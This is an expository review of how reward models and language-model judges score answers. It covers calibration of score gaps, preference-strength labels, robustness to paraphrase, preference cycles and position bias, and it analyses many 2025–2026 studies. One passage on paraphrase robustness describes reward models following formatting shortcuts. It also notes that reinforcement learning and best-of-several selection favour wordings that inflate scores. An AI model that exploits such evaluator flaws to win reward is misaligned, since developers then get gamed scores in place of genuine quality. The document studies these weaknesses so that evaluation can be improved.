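The loss constrains the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt. A one-point gap should mean that the higher-scoring answer is preferred at odds of 2.7 to 1. In practice, training may only weakly determine the scale of these gaps. If a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. Doubling a one-point gap, for example, cuts that pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.13. The size of a typical gap then depends on how long training runs and on any penalty for large scores.

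Large gaps are also hard to measure. Win rates of 99% and 99.9% look nearly the same in a modest sample, but they correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 points. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of similar value, which is in tension with their argument for comparing answers across prompts. Wide gaps do make it easier to label correctly which answer is better.

The gaps between a trained reward model's scores can imply far too much confidence. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and tested it on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs in which one answer is designated as better. In the 433 pairs that the model ranked wrongly, the worse answer scored 3.8 points higher on average, which would imply odds of 46 to 1 in its favour. Some gaps were as large as 20 points, or odds of nearly 500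 million to 1.

Rescaling can correct overconfidence as long as larger score gaps go with fewer errors. Peng and colleagues used half the pairs in a benchmark to fit a two-parameter curve that turns gaps into probabilities, then tested it on the other half. Predicted confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points for WildReward and 8.8 points for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. WildReward's accuracy was 77% or 78% overall, depending on the model's size, and 87% on the half of its verdicts with the largest gaps.

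The gap between two scores therefore tells us something about how reliable the model's choice is, but that isn't enough to make the scores an interval scale. The test measures how often the model picks the right answer, which may differ from how often people would prefer that answer. It also averages over all pairs. With a one-point gap, the model could be right almost every time on answers to a maths problem but only half the time on poems, and the average might not reveal the difference.

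### Do wider gaps mean stronger preferences?

Some datasets also record how much better one answer is than the other. HelpSteer2's annotators chose among seven levels, from −3 to +3. Developers have usually relied on rules of thumb to use such labels. The Llama 2 team, for example, tried requiring an extra margin of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the cutoffs between levels. Their model takes the difference between two answers' scores, adds logistic noise, and predicts the level whose interval contains the result. Training adjusts scores and cutoffs together, so the levels need not be evenly spaced.

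On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper also reports about 55% and 85%, respectively, on validation data. The held-out result is modest, because a model that always answered "tie" would probably be exactly right about 22% of the time. That estimate comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's count of 1,911 ties among the 8,677 labelled pairs in HelpSteer2's training set.

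Afsharrad and colleagues also took three reward models trained on strength labels with rule-of-thumb methods, froze their scores, and fitted only the cutoffs. The best model predicted the exact level for 16.1% of pairs, and all three were off by more than one level on more than half of the pairs. Fitting the cutoffs can correct for stretched or compressed gaps, so these results suggest that the models also put pairs in the wrong order of strength. Some of the failure may come from the fitting, which assumed noise of a fixed size.

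Joint training reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. When the wrong answer scored higher, its average lead also fell, from 3.8 points to 0.5, which the paper presents as a large fall in confident errors. The error count is better evidence of improvement, because it doesn't depend on the size of a point, which differs between the two models. The new method penalises large cutoffs, which can shrink the scores as well, so a fair comparison of the leads would also need to include how far ahead the right answer is when each model ranks it higher.

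Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned preference strength. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84% with clean strength labels, and it stayed between 81% and 85% when the researchers shifted some or all of those labels by one level.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* anchors ratings to quality directly by labeling answers as bad, normal or good and training their ratings toward 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, respectively. On RewardBench, the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. This measures confidence about the three quality levels, the distinction the extra labels are used to train. Better calibration makes a quality cutoff more trustworthy, but the distance between a 3 and a 7 still depends on where the designers set the boundaries.

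### Equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests distances between scores without fixing a unit. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

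Suppose a reward model gives two right answers, "red" and "violet", 3 points and 1 point, and gives a wrong answer, "brown", 0.5. It correctly ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "violet" is 2 points, while the gap between "violet" and "brown" is only 0.5. Doubling every score wouldn't change this result, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

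In the 2025 results, models that ranked answers well did not always space their scores well. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model that acts as a judge, scored 90.6. A smaller Skywork model with 4 billion parameters averaged 75.5 across the whole benchmark but scored only 67.4 on Ties. Judges that give whole-number ratings may have an advantage on Ties, because equally correct answers often get the same number on a coarse scale.

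Malik and colleagues designed the test with reinforcement learning in mind, since a large spread in scores among correct answers would push a language model toward "red" and away from "violet" even though both are correct. Passing the test is still only weak evidence of an interval scale, because they checked that each answer was clearly right or wrong.

### The same answer in other words

A scale of quality should give two wordings of the same answer about the same score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase the prompts and answers in RewardBench, then tested leading reward models on the result. Accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points in models that score one answer at a time. A generative model with 70 billion parameters, which reads both answers together, also lost 10 points.

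Other changes showed that the models were using shortcuts. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right answer's result is always in a box and the wrong answer's is always under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. The researchers also added the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. Among the models that score one answer at a time, accuracy on the code pairs dropped to between 10% and 56%. Some changes hardly affected the rankings but moved the scores a lot.

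Later tests have been more favourable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted after a language model rewrote every answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded only the prompts, and differences between three wordings accounted for 1% to 5% of the variation in scores. Two of the models they tested had lost 16 and 11 points of accuracy in Wu and colleagues' test, which suggests that the wording of answers matters more than the wording of prompts. Overfitting to RewardBench may also explain part of the contrast, because Wu and colleagues chose their models from the top of its leaderboard.

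Small differences in score are unreliable because rewording an answer can change its score. If a paraphrase typically moves a score by half a point, a lead of a quarter of a point is weak evidence that one answer is better, even though the model still ranks it higher. Averaging an answer's score over several wordings would give a better estimate of its quality and show how uncertain that estimate is. Reinforcement learning and best-of-several selection instead favour the highest-scoring wording, so they tend to pick answers whose wording happens to inflate their score.

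Wu and colleagues reduce the problem with a training penalty that grows with the squared difference between an answer's score and its paraphrase's score. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, the penalty cut the average loss of accuracy across all the transformations from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the original pairs also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. The loss from paraphrasing itself barely changed on these pairs (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), so most of the benefit came on transformations absent from training. Wu and colleagues also used reward models trained with and without the penalty to choose the best of 64 answers and to select training data for a language model. In these tests, an AI judge preferred the outputs from the penalised model up to 59% of the time.

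## How often do AI judges prefer in circles?

Unlike the usual reward model, an AI judge that compares two answers at a time can prefer in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Published rates range from 0% to 44% of triples. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so the rates mean little unless we know how the researchers handled ties, answer order and repeated comparisons.

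### Three chatbots at a time

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared 20 chatbots' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. For each pair of answers, the researchers asked the judge twice in each order, recorded the probability it gave to each answer, and averaged the four results.

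They then picked four groups of three chatbots, with large or small gaps in strength on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Their "hard" measure is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts break transitivity. It treats an average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and counts some patterns with ties as violations, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. An appendix repeats the count without this tie band, so almost all the remaining violations are true cycles.

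| Chatbots | Gaps in strength | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
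| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | small, small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity most often when all three chatbots were close in strength. The researchers found the same pattern when they checked every possible triple of the 20 chatbots.

Most of the violations in the headline figures involve ties, and even a judge with a perfect scale would produce some of those. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.52 and B beats C with probability 0.52. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 0.54 chance of beating C. The tie band counts the first two comparisons as ties and the third as a win, which is a violation even though the three probabilities fit one scale exactly.

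GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended so heavily on the order of the answers that at least one of the three comparisons flipped on over 96% of instructions, and its averaged probabilities clustered around 50%. If the small departures from 50% had been noise, about a quarter of the triples would have been cyclic, but 2% or less were. So besides its position bias, the judge had a weak but consistent ordering of the answers, which the tie band hid. Xu and colleagues suspect that this ordering reflects other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, rather than quality. That is plausible, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

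Their "soft" measure uses the probabilities themselves. It predicts each pair's win probability from the other two pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, then measures how far the observed probability is from the prediction (as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match). GPT-4-Turbo's average divergence rose from 0.112 for the group with two large gaps to 0.143 for the group with two small ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed near 0.26 across the groups.

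This measure also picks up position bias, because its formula compares probabilities before averaging over orders. For example, a judge might always give 95% to whichever answer comes first. If A and B are each listed before C, both beat C at 95%, so the formula predicts an even match between A and B. But the judge gives A 95% when A is listed before B. Position bias probably explains a good part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's score.

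Xu and colleagues also tried other prompts on the group with two small gaps. When GPT-4-Turbo was asked to explain its reasoning first, more of its verdicts stayed the same after a change of order, but the number of violations without the tie band rose from 23 to 47. Letting it declare ties as well raised the number to 92. Adding a checklist of criteria to the direct prompt made almost no difference.

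### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Leaderboards with one baseline rely on the assumption that the choice of baseline doesn't matter much. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept their place from one ranking to another.

They attribute this to non-transitive preferences, but the overall win rates contained no cycles, only milder departures from Bradley-Terry. For example, GPT-4-Turbo (here as a contestant) drew with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

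A judge with a noiseless scale can also produce rankings that depend on the baseline. Suppose chatbot A's answers are worth 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while B's are always worth 1. Against a baseline whose answers are always worth 2, A wins half the time and B never wins. Against a baseline worth 0.5, A still wins half the time but B always wins. The ranking reverses even though every verdict is consistent, because a win rate measures how often a chatbot beats the baseline, not by how much. Baseline-dependent rankings are therefore a problem for benchmarks but weak evidence against a latent utility scale.

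Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament as a remedy. Every chatbot is compared with every other one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. They checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes. With a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% for AlpacaEval to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 chatbots, the higher Kendall correlation means that 13 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 17. The length correction helped far more than the tournament did, since without it the round-robin ranking had 30 pairs in the wrong order.

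In a full round robin, each new chatbot has to play every existing one. To reduce the number of matches, the researchers also designed a tournament in which a newcomer plays one random opponent, gets a provisional score, and then repeatedly plays the closest-scoring chatbot it hasn't met. A newcomer to a leaderboard of 20 plays five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full round robin.

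### Counting triples or documents

Gupta and Kumar (2026) found in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that, on average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 67% of documents contained at least one cycle.

They used 30 news articles from the SummEval collection, with eight machine-written summaries of each. Four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) each compared every pair of summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

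Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a judge has 56 chances per article to produce a cycle. When Llama judged coherence, 0.8% of triples were cyclic, and 33% of articles contained at least one cycle. If triples were cyclic independently at that rate, 36% of articles would contain one, so the 33% mostly reflects the number of triples per article. With 20 summaries per article, almost every article would have contained a cycle at the same rate.

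The cycles are concentrated in certain articles. Mistral's cycle rate for coherence was 4.1%. If cycles occurred independently, 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only 50% did. One article accounted for 17 of Mistral's roughly 69 cycles. Eight items can form at most 20 cycles, and random choices would produce 14 on average, so the judge did no better than chance on that article.

Gupta and Kumar reasonably conclude that average rates hide unreliable documents. They also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't bring the rankings closer to human ones overall. The comparison was very coarse, though, because eight systems form only 28 pairs, and for each judge the repair changed agreement with people by at most one pair.

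### Why the rates differ

Ties make the largest difference to the measured rate. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare school reading passages for ease and student essays for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and treated a verdict that flipped as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both sets of texts. Violations involving ties made up 3.6% to 29.3%, and their rate correlated strongly with how often verdicts flipped (0.93). Brocai and Becker also cite *TrustJudge* (2025) as finding that ties accounted for 85% to 90% of violations.

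Cycle rates also depend on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It classes a triple as untestable if the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, for example because B beat both A and C. If the reported rates exclude those triples, a judge choosing at random would have a cycle rate of 50% rather than 25%, and we would need to roughly halve the figures before comparing them with the others.

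*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, an average of 44% for eight small open judges that rated how engaging six replies to a conversation were. This can't be an ordinary cycle rate, because six items form 20 triples and at most eight of those, or 40%, can be cyclic. The count probably treats the two orders in which each pair is shown as separate verdicts, so one triple can contain a cycle in each direction. A judge that always chose the first reply would then score 200%, because every triple would contain both cycles.

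| Study | Judges | Calls per pair | What counts | Share of triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | two in each order | cycles | 0.2–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | two in each order | cycles and tie violations | 4.0–8.4% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four mid-sized models | three in one order | cycles | 0.8–4.1% |
| Brocai and Becker | six small models | one in each order | cycles | 0.0% |
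| Brocai and Becker | six small models | one in each order | cycles and tie violations | 3.6–29.3% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | not comparable | cycles among testable triples | 4.7–15.3% |

Using a single order can raise or lower the rate of cycles. If Gupta and Kumar always showed the eight summaries in the same sequence, a judge that preferred the first summary in each pair would rank them in that sequence and never produce a cycle. If the order is random, the same bias adds randomness to the verdicts and creates cycles. When Xu and colleagues replaced their four calls with one call in a random order, even the overall win rates formed a cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

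Judges are less consistent when the answers they compare are close in quality. Gupta and Kumar's judges often had the most trouble with fluency, on which the summaries barely differ. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied this closeness on purpose. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers from models of very different strength (the easy set) and six from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (the hard set). All 13 judges were much less consistent on the hard set.

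### What Feng and colleagues' scores imply about cycles

That study covers the strongest judges of any here, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-Chat and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its statement that top models are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases refers to verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, not to circular preferences. A second score is meant to capture circularity. The judge compares six answers in all 15 possible pairs, in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

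Order flips account for most of this score. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, regardless of the other pairs. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of pairs, or 1.08 per question, and its score was 1.09. Breaking a circle of stable verdicts would take two further changes, because it would mean reversing the verdicts for both orders of some pair. Allowing for rounding, the remaining 0.01 implies that at most about 1% of easy questions contained such a circle, even counting circles with ties.

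The same calculation for the hard set gives ceilings of about 17% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8% for GPT-5-Chat and 21% for DeepSeek-R1. The true figures may be lower, because the remainder could have other sources. GPT-5-Chat's low ceiling is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the model contradicted itself on 44% of hard pairs. A ranking can settle a contradictory pair either way, so fewer stable verdicts were left to form a circle.

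The effect of reasoning isn't settled. Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort. Most judges got worse when told to answer without an explanation, but a few strong ones improved on the hard set. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found more violations when GPT-4-Turbo explained its answers. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

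Feng and colleagues believe that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair, order flips fell by 16% and the circularity score fell by 11%. Shifting criteria could create real circles, as they did for Tversky's employer, but order flips fell more than the circularity score, so the experiment provides little evidence about circles in particular.

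Twenty graduate-level annotators contradicted one another on 33% of hard pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the 33% includes disagreement between people as well as individual inconsistency.

### Noise or real circles?

Gupta and Kumar compare their rates only with coin-tossing, not with a noisy scale. A perfect Bradley-Terry judge would produce cycles in 3.3% of triples if eight summaries were spaced one point apart, and in 1.1% if they were 1.5 points apart. The rates of 0.8% to 4.1% are therefore about what a noisy scale would produce. A noisy scale would also fit the concentration of cycles in a few articles, because some articles will have summaries of nearly equal quality. Gupta and Kumar don't report whether the same cycles came back across the three repeats, which could have helped to distinguish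 noise from consistent circular preferences.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) compared three small open models, used as judges, with a Bradley-Terry simulation and concluded that the judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The judges compared people in need of housing or emergency care and decided who should have priority. As the number of people grew, the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same for the judges but fell towards zero in the simulation.

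The simulation places each new item one step beyond the last on the scale, so most pairs end up far apart. In the experiment, the smaller groups were random samples of the larger one. A random sample of people has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full group, whatever process produced the verdicts, so the flat line is not evidence against a scale.

The same study also found that Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most on three of them, but its rankings were the most similar from one run to the next. Avoiding cycles within a run is different from ranking consistently across runs, because a judge could follow a different ordering on each run.

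The best evidence that stable circles are rare comes from verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped. In Xu and colleagues' closest group, all three of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts stayed the same on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a cycle. The researchers take such cases as a sign that position bias isn't the only cause of circular preferences, but one case in 217 could easily be noise. The other 588 instructions had 22 cycles without the tie band. The higher rate doesn't prove that position bias caused those cycles, because verdicts flip mostly when answers are close, which is also when noise creates cycles.

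Brocai and Becker argue that a Bradley-Terry judge should be inconsistent on close pairs, and that this does little harm to its ranking. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of reading passage pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on pairs that people had ranked far apart predicted agreement with human rankings (a correlation of 0.90). The share of non-transitive triples was a weaker predictor, and its correlation of −0.61 was not significant with only 12 data points.

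Their finding of no strict cycles is the strongest result in favour of a single ordering, but it has two limitations. They counted every flipped verdict as a tie, which removes many of the close pairs where a cycle was most likely. Ease of reading is also close to a single quality, so a judge has little opportunity to switch criteria. Butler and Pogrebna designed triples of lotteries to provoke cycles, but none of these studies did the same with answers.

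## How much of the inconsistency is position bias?

Judges are far more likely to reverse their verdict when two answers swap places than to form a preference cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues had three small judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbots' answers, reports an average inconsistency rate of 31% for eight judges and 24% for the best of them.

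These figures are compatible with a latent utility scale, because a judge could have a stable score for every answer and also add a bonus for whichever answer comes first.

### A constant bias on top of a scale

We can add such a bonus, g, to the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds that A beats B are then

s_A − s_B + g if A comes first, and s_A − s_B − g if A comes second.

Suppose A's score is 0.5 higher than B's and g is 1. A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second. The judge usually picks whichever answer comes first, although neither score has changed. A negative g would favour the second answer in the same way.

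Swapping the answers separates the bias from the preference. The two log-odds here are 1.5 and −0.5. Half their sum is the true difference, 0.5, and half the gap between them is the bias, g. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that one order is not enough to separate the two. Here, the 82% win rate in one order would also fit a true difference of 1.5 with no bias.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can sometimes estimate g even if each pair appears in only one order. If A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, the score differences cancel around the loop, and the three log-odds of choosing the first answer add up to 3g. But this assumes that the judge has no circular preferences. Rates of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C could reflect circular preferences, with a cyclic part of 0.43 in log-odds on each pair, but a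 judge with a perfect scale and a g of 0.43 would produce the same rates in this arrangement. Researchers can distinguish circular preferences from position bias only by also showing the pairs in the opposite order.

Some reversals would happen even without position bias. In the example, verdicts from opposite orders conflict 57.8% of the time, but two verdicts from the same order already conflict 38.4% of the time on average. The difference of 19.4 points is due to order, and it always equals the square of the difference between the two win rates. Measuring it requires repeating comparisons in the same order as well as swapping the order. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared edited videos and gave the same verdict on 83% to 87% of reruns in the same order. Win rates still changed sharply when the order was swapped, so random sampling can't be the main cause of that change.

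### What each remedy recovers

The most common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. In the example, this gives A a 60% chance of winning, while the figure without bias is 62%. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the difference of 0.5 exactly. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities pulls a preference towards 50% whenever g isn't zero, but never changes which answer is ahead.

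A g of 1 does little damage. A true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.40 on the log-odds scale and a gap of 1 becomes 0.80, so the scale shrinks by about a fifth. With a g of 4.7, a gap of 1 becomes 0.04 and a gap of 4 becomes 0.69, so a gap that is 4 times as large appears 17 times as large. After this kind of averaging, a judge with perfect Bradley-Terry scores would clearly fail the product rule. It would still pass strong stochastic transitivity, because the averaged win rate keeps rising with the true difference.

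Many researchers instead count a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped as a tie. If the judge always gives its more likely verdict, as it does with random sampling switched off, every gap smaller than g becomes a tie, and A's lead of 0.5 disappears. With sampling on, the lead can be recovered from the verdicts that stay the same in both orders, but this takes many repeats of the same pair. A wins in both orders 30.9% of the time and B 11.4% of the time. The natural log of the ratio of these two rates is 1, exactly twice the true difference, whatever the value of g.

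Averaging log-odds is also impractical when judges return only a verdict, because a win rate of 100% in a small sample has infinite log-odds. Joint models avoid this problem by estimating all the scores and g together from many comparisons. Cai and colleagues fitted one to more than 410,000 judgments by 21 judges. When they kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons from five order-sensitive judges, a model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while their model's performance stayed stable.

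Balancing the order is harder with more than two options. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, had Qwen3-8B pick one of 20 labels for a text. Shuffling the labels changed 17% to 19% of its choices. Averaging over 20 rotations of the list, which puts every label in every position once, reduced this only to 10% to 11%, because the rotations preserve much of the original sequence. With two labels, the rotations cover both possible orders, and fewer than 1% of choices changed.

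Huang and colleagues remove the remaining dependence on input order by scoring each option alone, then comparing the top few in rotations of the resulting ranking. Shuffling the input can no longer change the choice, but position may still influence it. For example, sorting two answers alphabetically before judging them would also make the verdict independent of input order, without reducing the position bias at all.

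*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method for training judges that rewards them both for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict whichever answer comes first. The reward for correctness is essential, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also give the same verdict in both orders.

### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. They turned random sampling off and allowed ties. Their bias coefficient is half of g as defined above, so the table lists twice their value.

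| Judge | Estimated g | Inconsistent pairs | Chose second place both times | Chose first place both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.1 | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

If a constant g were the only cause of reversals, they would all favor the same place. We can roughly estimate its contribution by assuming that reversals with other causes favor first and second place equally often. On that assumption, a fixed preference for second place explains 87% of Claude Haiku's inconsistent pairs and 75% of GPT-4o mini's, but only 21% of DeepSeek's. The values of g are less certain than the counts because the judges gave verdicts without probabilities, so the estimates depend partly on how much we assume the summaries differ in quality.

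Other studies also find biases in both directions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a g of +1.08 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It also finds that GPT-4o mini strongly prefers the second answer when two answers are equally good. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

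*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates position bias together with judges' preferences for longer answers and for models from their own family. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the average position term is −0.165, which would give the second of two equal answers a 54% chance of winning. The printed confidence interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, since the estimate lies halfway between −0.253 and −0.076. The position term varied across judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, so the average describes few of them well.

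Even a moderate bias can determine the result if the order is unbalanced. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran small tournaments in which the answer listed earlier always came first in the prompt. With four answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the last one top 45% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano ranked the first one top 68% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%. Tournaments like these can produce a tidy ranking that mostly reflects the order of the list.

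### Larger models and longer reasoning

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option through all four positions and measuring the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Larger models did not always have smaller gaps. The gap was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.1 for the far larger Qwen3-235B.

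Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap to about 5 points or less for all but two of them. GPT-5.2's gap didn't change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias.

That conclusion may not carry over to judges, because these questions have right answers. A model that knows the answer sees a large difference between the options, so the bias rarely changes its choice. With a g of 1, as in the first example, and a true difference of 5, the better option wins 99.8% of the time in first place and 98.2% in second, a gap of less than 2 points. Larger models and longer reasoning could therefore shrink the gap in accuracy by improving knowledge, without weakening the bias. A judge comparing two good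 essays would not get the same benefit.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices that have no right answer. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias rose in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and reversed direction in the fourth. Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, which may account for part of the increase. These were small models, and GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were more consistent across swapped orders when it explained its reasoning, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model and the task.

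### When the bias is not constant

Position bias looks strongest when two answers are close in quality. This would happen even if the bias always added the same amount, g, to the score of the answer in the favored position, because g can reverse a verdict only when the true gap between the answers is smaller than g. More reversals among close pairs are therefore not evidence that the bias is larger for those pairs.

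If g grows as answers get closer, averaging each pair's log-odds over the two orders still works, as long as both answers gain equally from coming first. Most other corrections fail. Suppose A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0, and g is 2 for neighbours but zero for A against C. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds gives win rates of 55% for A over B and for B over C, and 73% for A over C. The product rule would predict 61% for A over C, so the scale looks stretched at long distances. Subtracting the same g from every comparison would correct the close pairs too little and the distant pair too much.

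Random variation in the bias does less harm. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose bias varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, and fitted a single g to each judge. The Kendall correlation with the true ranking fell only from about 0.98 to 0.93. Much of the variation cancelled out because it was unrelated to the answers' content.

Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a position bias that depends on content. Suppose long answers gain 2 points from coming first and short answers gain nothing. If a long answer and a short one are equally good, the long one's log-odds of being preferred are 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The average is 1, which still favors the long answer. The comparisons can show that order matters more for the long answer, but not whether its score in first place or in second place is the right one.

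Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove a related limit for biases unrelated to order. An answer that seems to score 2 could have a quality of 2, or a quality of 1 plus a length bonus of 1. Both explanations predict the same result in every comparison, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more data. On 48 real sets of judgments, changing the assumed length bonus did not measurably change how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The bonus can be measured by showing the same content at two different lengths.

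Correcting for order yields a scale of what the judge favours, which may include length or style as well as quality. Position bias can also be small on average but large for particular answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of entries in scoring rubrics, and the judge with the lowest average bias still changed its top-ranked answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

### What does a reversal express?

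*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias, where something irrelevant to quality affects the verdict, from error, where the judge misjudges quality. A verdict that reverses when the answers are swapped fits this definition of bias, but order may have had so much influence because the judge could hardly tell the answers apart.

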